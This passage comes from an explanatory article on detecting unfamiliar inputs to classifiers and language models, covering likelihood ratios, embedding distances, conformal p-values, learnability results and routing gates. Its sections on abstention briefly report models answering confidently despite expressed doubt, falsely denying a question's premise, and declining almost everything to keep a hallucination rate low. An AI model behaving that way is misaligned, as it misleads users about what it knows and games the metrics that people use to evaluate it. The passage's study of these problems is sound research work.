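| SGD | 86.1% | 38.7% | 59.0% | 81.3% | 83.2% |
| MultiWOZ | 87.3% | 37.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% | 88.4% |

Unlike SEG, this gate improved accuracy on both groups. But it needs unlabelled traffic that already includes requests for the unseen intents, so its results aren't directly comparable with SEG's. A bank could collect such traffic once customers start asking to freeze their cards. Neither paper's zero-shot tests include out-of-scope requests, and either gate would have to assign a banking intent to a request for a joke.

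### Why likelihood can rank requests backwards

A language model offers an obvious novelty score, since it can compute how probable a text is. It multiplies the probability of each word given the words before it:

p(x) = p(x_1) × p(x_2|x_1) × … × p(x_T|x_1, …, x_(T−1))

A language model computes the likelihood of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Each probability is at most 1, so longer texts tend to get lower likelihoods whatever they are about. Zhang and colleagues used long posts from internet discussion groups as familiar text and short sentences from film reviews as unfamiliar text. The likelihood under Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.008, which means that the unfamiliar text had the higher likelihood in nearly every pair.

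Their remedy compares the original "base" model with a copy tuned on the familiar text:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x)

Suppose a company has tuned a model on banking requests. The log probabilities here are invented.

| Request | Base model | Tuned model | log S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking | −38 | −26 | −12 |
| Tell me a joke | −14 | −17 | 3 |

Either model alone rates the joke as more probable than the banking request because the joke is shorter. The ratio gives the joke the higher novelty score because tuning made the banking request more probable and the joke less probable. In theory, the optimal score is the ratio of the OOD density to the familiar density. The ratio used here has that form, with the base model approximating the density of everything else people write.

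The ratio's AUROC was 1.000 on the discussion posts and film reviews. It was 0.917 on CLINC150, where out-of-scope requests resemble the others, against 0.821 for likelihood alone. The ratio did worse than likelihood on spam text messages (0.866 against 0.960). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to deliberate misspellings, to which a base model trained on ordinary language also assigns low likelihood.

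Unfamiliar requests are harder to detect when they are short questions to a specialised model. Zhang and colleagues had each model answer the question first, then computed the ratio for different parts of the exchange. The unfamiliar inputs here are general yes-or-no questions, and the figures are AUROC.

| Specialised model | Question only | Answer only | Answer given the question |
|---|---|---|---|
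| Mathematics | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.751 |
| Law | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.131 |

The score that works best for the mathematics model does far worse than guessing for the law model. The answer-only ratio is the safest choice because it stayed above 0.5 in every test, but the model has to write an answer before the system can decide whether the model should have received the request.

### Distances between hidden states

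Other detectors use embeddings, the vectors a model computes internally for each token (a word or word fragment). Many average a text's embeddings and measure how far the average is from those of familiar texts. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging can hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. For example, if a familiar text has token embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an unfamiliar text has (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both averages are (0, 0).

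Their method, AP-OOD, learns which tokens to weight most heavily and compares several of these weighted averages. They tested it on a model tuned to summarise BBC articles. Perplexity, the third score in the table, uses the average log probability per token of the summary, so it corrects for length. The figures are AUROC values.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Other newspapers | Reddit posts | Chat dialogues |
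|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-OOD | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Distance of the average embedding | 0.690 | 0.864 | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.417 | 0.529 | 0.826 | 0.779 |

The CNN and Daily Mail articles had lower perplexity than the BBC articles, so they ranked as more familiar. Earlier research found that a summariser trained on BBC articles often produced "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles. A stock sentence like that is easy to predict, which may explain the low perplexity.

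AP-OOD did much worse on English-to-French translation. Its best version had an average FPR95 of 70.4%, against 77.1% for perplexity. On legal texts, that version had an AUROC of only 0.574.

*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested small open models and found that text length can inflate embedding-based results too. One score separated spam from normal messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when the spam and normal messages were similar in length.

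Distances can also rank inputs backwards for a reason unrelated to length. On a set of hateful and ordinary tweets, a classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.644, while distance from the ordinary tweets, computed from the same nine features, reached only 0.444. The hateful tweets' centre was further away, but they formed a tighter cluster. A group's average squared distance from the reference point is the squared distance of its centre plus its spread around that centre. For example, if the centre's squared distance and the spread are 0 and 9 for ordinary tweets, and 1 and 6 for hateful ones, the hateful tweets have the smaller average squared distance, 7 against 9.

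The reversal also appeared with ironic tweets (0.435) but not with spam or jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions. An operator therefore needs some labelled examples to check whether a larger distance means a less familiar request.

### The list behind each score

A developer can also put the intents in a prompt and ask a language model whether a request fits any of them. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found that all the large models it tested detected out-of-scope requests better when the prompt listed fewer intents. Smaller BERT-type classifiers were best at detecting out-of-scope requests but worse at identifying the intent of in-scope ones.

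All of these scores need someone to define what is familiar. A prompt states it in a list, the likelihood ratio uses a model tuned on one kind of text, and a distance needs reference examples. Saghir defines OOD as different from that reference, whether or not similar text was in the model's original training data. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that tuning on in-distribution data can improve detection, which makes sense if tuning gives the model its definition of "familiar".

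A general-purpose chatbot has no equivalent reference, because no list covers what it should accept. Its users may want a recipe, a proof or a poem. The training data can't serve as the reference either, because developers often keep it secret. Hofmann and colleagues add that the data is so broad that unfamiliar examples are hard to find, and that training in several phases makes it unclear which phase should define "familiar".

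Testers who can't see a model's training data can still test it on unfamiliar concepts by inventing them. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist and so can't have been in the training data as real ones. It found that a model's behaviour on these concepts reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real ones. This helps in comparing models, but an operator still can't tell whether a particular request is familiar to a model.

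### Familiar requests with wrong answers

Even a perfect measure of familiarity wouldn't show which answers to trust. If someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, the request is familiar, but the dose can't be calculated without the dog's weight. A request to add numbers nobody has written down before is unfamiliar, but it may be easy to answer.

A model can also be uncertain about how to word an answer. Hofmann and colleagues note that an article has many equally good summaries, so a model may spread its probability over many wordings even when the article is familiar. A translation leaves less choice of wording. They give this difference as the reason perplexity was competitive with embeddings for translation but not for summaries.

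*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests models on the same multiple-choice question twice, once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions include an option to abstain, which is correct only in the second. The question is equally familiar both times, so a detector that measured only the question's familiarity could not determine when to abstain.

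Some OOD detection methods may still help if applied to the model's answer. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of each next token as a classification. The classes are the tokens in the vocabulary, which is a fixed list, unlike the set of possible tasks. They report strong detection of false or unsupported answers on reasoning tasks, without extra training.

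*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions with missing details, false premises, no known answer and similar problems. The models often answered when they should have abstained. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Two models tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

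A more current test, AA-Omniscience, asks factual questions and penalises wrong answers but not declining to answer. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, GPT-6 Astra has the highest index, 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 is next with 43. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 67%. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, more than twice the 9% or so that it declined or got partly right.

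MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, has the lowest hallucination rate on the same test, at 1%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so a model can keep it low by declining to answer almost every question. Similarly, a gate can catch every unseen input by rejecting every input.

Models can also decline misleadingly, by rejecting a question's premise instead of admitting that they don't know. For example, they may reply that an event never happened. *DeclineCraft* (2026) found that premise denials made up 32.4% of responses to its unanswerable questions when models had no documents to consult, and 13.8% when they could retrieve documents once.

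### Deciding where a request should go

A gate is more useful when its job is only to choose which system handles a request. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, added one to the intent classifier of a commercial assistant that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day:

1. The existing classifier, a small and fast model, names an intent.
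2. An uncertainty score measures how poorly patterns learned from the training requests can reconstruct the new request's embedding.
3. If the score is above a threshold, a larger language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads descriptions of the classifier's three best guesses and picks one of them or "out of scope".

The larger model learns to reject out-of-scope requests using only in-scope examples. The researchers show it each example twice, once with the correct intent among three candidates and once with three wrong candidates, in which case the right response is "out of scope". COSMO's gate learned from held-out animals in much the same way.

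On 6,492 real requests with 42 intents, this tuning raised the share of out-of-scope requests caught from 40.3% to 69.8% when the larger model handled everything. In-scope accuracy rose from 76.8% to 85.6%. Passing only the more uncertain requests to the larger model gave an overall F1 of 0.857, compared with 0.850 when it handled everything, so the gate saved computing time without lowering F1.

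About half of the requests that the tuned model rejected were in scope. Larson and colleagues consider this mistake less serious than accepting an out-of-scope request, because the assistant can ask the user to rephrase instead of giving a completely wrong response. Too many rejections still make an assistant useless. On requests to an online gaming company, a rival method caught 95.0% of out-of-scope requests but correctly classified only 41.1% of in-scope ones. Zaera and colleagues' system caught 74.8% of out-of-scope requests and correctly classified 55.7% of in-scope ones.

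As a safety measure, Anthropic routes some requests from its model Claude Fable 5 to an older one, Claude Opus 4.8, based on their topic. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in an Artificial Analysis index of economically useful work, mostly on science questions. Many of those tasks were presumably harmless, so the routing also disadvantages ordinary users.

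This kind of gate checks requests for listed topics, which may be familiar to the model. Anthropic restricts these topics because it considers the model's abilities in them dangerous, so the list can change with the model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 answers biology and chemistry questions itself because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those fields.

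## What error rates can be guaranteed in service?

A detector in service can raise a false alarm on a familiar input, such as a photograph of a cow, or miss an unfamiliar one, such as a photograph of a platypus. An operator can use a sample of familiar inputs to put a limit on the false alarm rate, as long as conditions stay the same. Putting a limit on the miss rate requires assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs.

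### Ranking a new score among familiar ones

Conformal anomaly detection turns any novelty score into a decision with a known limit on false alarms. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard version:

1. Train the detector on one set of familiar inputs.
2. Compute its novelty scores for n other familiar inputs, the calibration set.
3. Score the new input and count how many calibration scores are at least as high.
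4. Compute p = (1 + count) / (n + 1).
5. Flag the input if p is at most 0.05.

Suppose the calibration set has 999 photographs. If 20 of them score at least as high as a new photograph, p is 21/1,000 = 0.021 and the detector flags the new photograph. The detector still flags it if the count is 49, where p is exactly 0.050, but accepts it if the count is 50, where p is 0.051.

If the new photograph is familiar, its score is equally likely to come anywhere from 1st to 1,000th when ranked with the 999 others. The detector flags only the top 50, so however good or bad it is, its chance of a false alarm is 5%, or slightly less if there are ties.

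The calibration set needs at least 19 inputs, because with 18 the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or 0.053, and the detector would never flag anything.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that an operator has only one set, which may give a higher rate. With 999 calibration inputs, about one set in 20 gives a long-run false alarm rate above 6.2%. With 99 inputs, about one in 20 gives a rate above 9%. Bates and colleagues derive stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, though the detector may then catch fewer outliers. For a single threshold and 999 calibration inputs, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.039 is enough to keep the false alarm rate within 5% for 95% of calibration sets.

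When unfamiliar inputs are rare and most alarms are false, an operator can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of alarms that are false. For a batch of m inputs and a target share α, it sorts the p-values from low to high, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values. Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated it on Shuttle, a public dataset, with 1,000 calibration inputs and a target of 20%. The detector caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false.

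Rare anomalies need a larger calibration set. Flagging ten photographs out of 1,000 with a target of 10% requires the tenth-smallest p-value to be at most 0.001. That is the lowest p-value that 999 calibration photographs can give, so all ten would have to score higher than every calibration photograph.

### When familiar inputs change

The argument about ranks requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new familiar input is equally likely. The calibration photographs must come from the same source as the later ones and must not have been used to train the detector. Chen and colleagues' boundary gate breaks the second condition because it uses training images to set the share of inputs it accepts.

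Appearance shift breaks the first condition. If the scores of familiar photographs follow a bell curve and a new camera raises them all by 0.6 standard deviations, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 15%, so the formula's p-values are no longer valid.

A change in the mix of familiar classes can also raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose the detector flags 2% of cows and 20% of seals, and a sixth of the calibration photographs show seals while the rest show cows. If seals later make up half of the familiar photographs, the overall rate rises from 5% to 11%, even though neither animal's appearance has changed.

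If the operator knows how the mix has changed, weights can correct for it. *ConfHit* (2026) gives the formula, which Jin and Candès proposed:

p = [w(new) + Σ w(x_i) over calibration inputs that score at least as high] / [w(new) + Σ w(x_i) over all calibration inputs]

The weight w is the current frequency of that sort of input divided by its frequency during calibration. In the example, it is 3 for seals and 0.6 for cows. Suppose the calibration set has 166 seals and 833 cows, and 27 seals and 13 cows score at least as high as a new photograph of a cow. Without weights, p is 41/1,000 = 0.041, and the detector raises a false alarm. With them, p is 89.4/998.4 ≈ 0.09, so the detector accepts the cow.

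A new camera is harder to correct for, because nobody knows the weights. When there are many alarms, weighting also requires a procedure other than Benjamini–Hochberg. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) explains that weighted p-values lack the property that makes the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure valid.

In a GZSL system, an operator can calibrate an alarm only on the seen classes. If the alarm is meant to reject only unlisted classes, the 5% limit on false alarms covers cows and zebras, which are seen classes, but not horses, which are listed but unseen. The detector could reject most horses and still meet the limit.

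### Why misses have no matching limit

A detector that gave every input a random score would meet the 5% limit. It would flag 5% of familiar inputs and 5% of unfamiliar ones, so it would miss 95% of the unfamiliar ones. A detector could miss all of them if they scored lower than familiar inputs, as with the short film reviews to which Llama 2 assigned higher probabilities than to long posts.

*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) gives an extreme case. It tests a running statistic that grows when p-values stop being evenly spread, which normally indicates that the data have changed. The data were pairs of numbers, x and y, which both averaged 0 at first, and y tended to be half of x. The score measured how well y fitted that relationship. When the averages moved to (2, 2), the statistic passed 10^255. When they moved much further, to (20, 10), it didn't grow at all, because 10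 is half of 20 and the relationship still held.

The same score would still have predicted y well, so the change was harmless for that purpose. But anyone using the statistic to detect new conditions would have missed a shift that is obvious on a plot. Hallberg Szabadváry found that adding a second score, based on distance from the old average, revealed this shift, though both scores might miss other shifts.

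An operator with labelled examples of unfamiliar inputs can limit misses by calibrating the threshold on those instead of on familiar inputs. With 999 horse photographs as the calibration set, the same ranking argument gives a threshold that misses at most 5% of horses. The guarantee doesn't cover other unfamiliar animals, such as platypuses. It also doesn't limit false alarms, since a threshold low enough to catch 95% of horses may also flag most zebras.

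### When a detector can learn from familiar examples

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any algorithm can overcome this with enough familiar data in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, which won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS. Their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), also covers AUROC.

They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, can perform as close as desired to the best rule available to it. It must do so for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data in a permitted collection, and the theorems' conclusions depend on what that collection contains.

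If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can have any distribution, detection isn't learnable, because the two may overlap. Suppose 20% of familiar photographs are blurred and all unfamiliar ones are. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, accepting blurred photographs gives an error rate of 10% and rejecting them gives 18%. If 30% are unfamiliar, accepting gives 30% and rejecting gives 14%. The better rule differs between the two cases, but the familiar training photographs are the same in both, so no algorithm can learn from them which rule to use.

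AUROC doesn't depend on the share of unfamiliar inputs, but the training data still don't determine the best ranking. The best ranking puts cow-like pictures nearer the unfamiliar end if the unfamiliar animals look like cows, and seal-like pictures nearer that end if they look like seals, but the training data are the same in both cases.

Ruling out overlap doesn't solve the problem by itself, because any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an input in a gap could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256^3,072 possible CIFAR-10 images, so meeting it provides little assurance in practice.

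The positive results need stronger assumptions. When the familiar dataset is fixed, as it usually is for a developer, detection is learnable exactly when a single rule can come close to the lowest possible error on both the familiar inputs and every permitted kind of unfamiliar input. Fang and colleagues conclude that a detector can learn to reject images whose labels and styles both differ clearly from the familiar ones, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

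Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They let the number of examples needed vary from one familiar dataset to another, with no fixed maximum. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs isn't enough to make detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input is further than a known distance τ from all familiar ones.

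In that case, the rule is to accept an input if it lies within τ of a training example and reject it otherwise. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region. Conformal detection, by contrast, limits false alarms but not misses.

If the familiar inputs were spread evenly through a 50-dimensional cube with sides of 2τ, the rule would need more than 10^27 examples to accept even half of them. Real features probably occupy much less of their space, so the number needed in practice could be far lower. The assumption about τ is a more serious difficulty, because a cerulean warbler may lie closer to a seen warbler than two photographs of the seen species lie to each other.

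In a GZSL system, the class descriptions provide an assumption of this sort by narrowing down what unfamiliar inputs might look like. The theorems of Sekeh and Wisell depend on another assumption, a gap between average cosines. Neither assumption helps much with an input from a class that nobody has described, such as a platypus when the system has no description of one.

### Model errors and new classes

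Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) for failure detection, where a detector is judged by the model errors it catches. They call the inputs a particular model gets wrong "out of model scope".

One of their examples uses CIFAR-10 photographs and a network that classifies 93.7% of the originals correctly. At a brightness factor of 2, accuracy is 80.4%, so a detector that flagged all the photographs as OOD would discard four correct answers for every wrong one. At a factor of 4, accuracy is 37.9%, and flagging them all makes more sense.

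In their main experiment, they assumed a perfect OOD detector and tested two networks on three in-distribution datasets, each paired with nine OOD sets. When the OOD images came from new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the networks' errors in most cases, because the networks also misclassify in-distribution images. It did worse on changes in appearance and on images altered to fool the network.

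The 7% depends on how many new-class images the test contains. If 1% of 10,000 inputs belong to new classes, the network with 93.7% accuracy gets all 100 of those wrong, along with about 624 of the 9,900 familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector would catch 100 of the 724 errors, or 14%.

Guérin and colleagues also found that the two tests rank detectors differently, so the best OOD detector may not be the best at catching errors. One detector draws boxes around the features of the training images. Leaving out the images that the network had misclassified raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at 68%.

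There are still good reasons to have a separate novelty alarm. An ordinary classifier is always wrong about a new class, so a correct novelty alarm never discards a right answer. Novelty alarms and error alarms also call for different repairs. If the system confuses a cow with a zebra, a person can correct the label, but if platypuses keep turning up, someone needs to add "platypus" to the list of classes. Developers can also test an error detector thoroughly only on errors for which they have labelled examples, and new classes by definition have none.

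According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes between monitoring a system's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. The paper proposes a monitor for the internal representation that discards a prediction if the features the landing system relies on are absent. An image can look normal and produce a confident output without activating those features. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), also about landing, distinguishes error monitoring from OOD detection but notes that many of the same methods can serve for both.

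Two alarms are useful in a GZSL system, one for inputs from unlisted classes and one for likely mistakes, including the gate's. An alarm for every unseen class would also reject correctly named inputs from those classes, such as horses.

Missed errors on familiar inputs are easier to limit than missed novelties, because an operator can collect examples of them. The operator calibrates the system on inputs that the model got wrong, and the system accepts a new answer only if the model's confidence is higher than it was on nearly all of those inputs. With 99 such errors, the threshold can be set to accept at most 5% of future errors, as long as those are exchangeable with the 99. At 93.7% accuracy, finding 99 errors takes about 1,600 labelled inputs. The system may also reject many correct answers.

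### Rejecting internet traffic

Raising the share of internet traffic that is rejected from 10% to 30% can increase the detection of unknown traffic by up to 60%, according to the online abstract of *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic* (Meiri, Dubin and colleagues, 2025). The abstract in the paper gives the figure as 50%, and the paper's results show increases of 35 to 52 percentage points.

Meiri and colleagues trained a small network on the sizes and directions of 100 successive packets in each connection. One version separated malware from harmless traffic, and another identified eight types of application. On traffic from known classes, they were 98% and 94% accurate. Adding connections from unknown classes lowered these accuracies to 73% and 74%.

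They then tried two detectors. ODIN uses adjusted softmax scores, while GradBP measures how strongly an input would change the network if training continued. Each cell in the table gives the results when the system rejects 10%, 30% and 50% of all flows.

| Task and detector | Unknown flows rejected | Known flows rejected | Accuracy on accepted flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, ODIN | 31%, 66%, 75% | 3%, 18%, 41% | 79%, 87%, 87% |
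| Malware, GradBP | 30%, 82%, 98% | 3%, 12%, 33% | 79%, 93%, 99% |
| Applications, ODIN | 21%, 70%, 92% | 7%, 20%, 39% | 79%, 90%, 96% |
| Applications, GradBP | 20%, 59%, 84% | 7%, 22%, 41% | 78%, 87%, 93% |

Part of the increase from 10% to 30% comes simply from rejecting more flows. The figures imply that about a quarter of the flows in the malware test were unknown, so a system that rejects 10% of flows can catch at most about 40% of the unknown ones, however good its detector is. A system that rejects 30% could catch all of them. The abstracts also say that false detections may rise by less than 10%, but this is true only of GradBP on malware. In the other three rows, false detections rose by 13 to 15 points.

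The remaining errors were serious. With 30% of flows rejected, GradBP missed 362 unknown flows in the malware test, and the network labelled 193 of them harmless. ODIN's best setting rejected 31% of flows and missed 661 unknown ones, of which the network labelled 659 harmless.

On malware, a classifier with an extra "unknown" class caught 86% of unknown flows while rejecting only 2% of known ones. But it had trained on examples from the same collection as the unknown flows, and a real operator wouldn't have those examples.

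Nobody in this study reviewed the rejected flows. At the 30% setting, a network carrying a million flows would have 300,000 rejections a day, far too many for people to check.

### Passing cases to people

Medical diagnosis has fewer cases and more at stake in each. TRUECAM, a framework published in June 2026, wraps around existing models that classify lung cancer from digitised tissue slides. CLP Magazine reports that it helps with clear-cut cases and passes uncertain ones to pathologists. In computational experiments, models were consistently more accurate with TRUECAM than without it.

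Higher accuracy on the cases a model keeps has to be weighed against the number it refers. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 slides wrong and refers 200 slides to pathologists, including 70 of the errors. Its accuracy is 96% on the 800 it keeps, up from 90% on all 1,000. If the pathologists misread 5% of the referred slides, their ten errors and the model's remaining 30 make 40 in total. Referring 200 slides at random would have left about 80 errors among the 800 kept.

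Conformal detection can limit the part of the pathologists' workload that comes from familiar slides. At the 5% threshold, the system refers at most 5% of these on average, plus any unfamiliar slides it catches. A new scanner could triple the referral rate for familiar slides, as the new camera did in the earlier example. The pathologists would notice the longer queue, but they would not notice a new tissue type that the detector accepts.

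Checking a random sample of accepted cases covers every kind of error, including those no alarm is designed to catch. If pathologists review 300 accepted slides and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted slides was below 1%. In the example above, they would find about 11 mistakes. The result applies only to the period they sampled, so they have to repeat the check when the scanner or the patients change.
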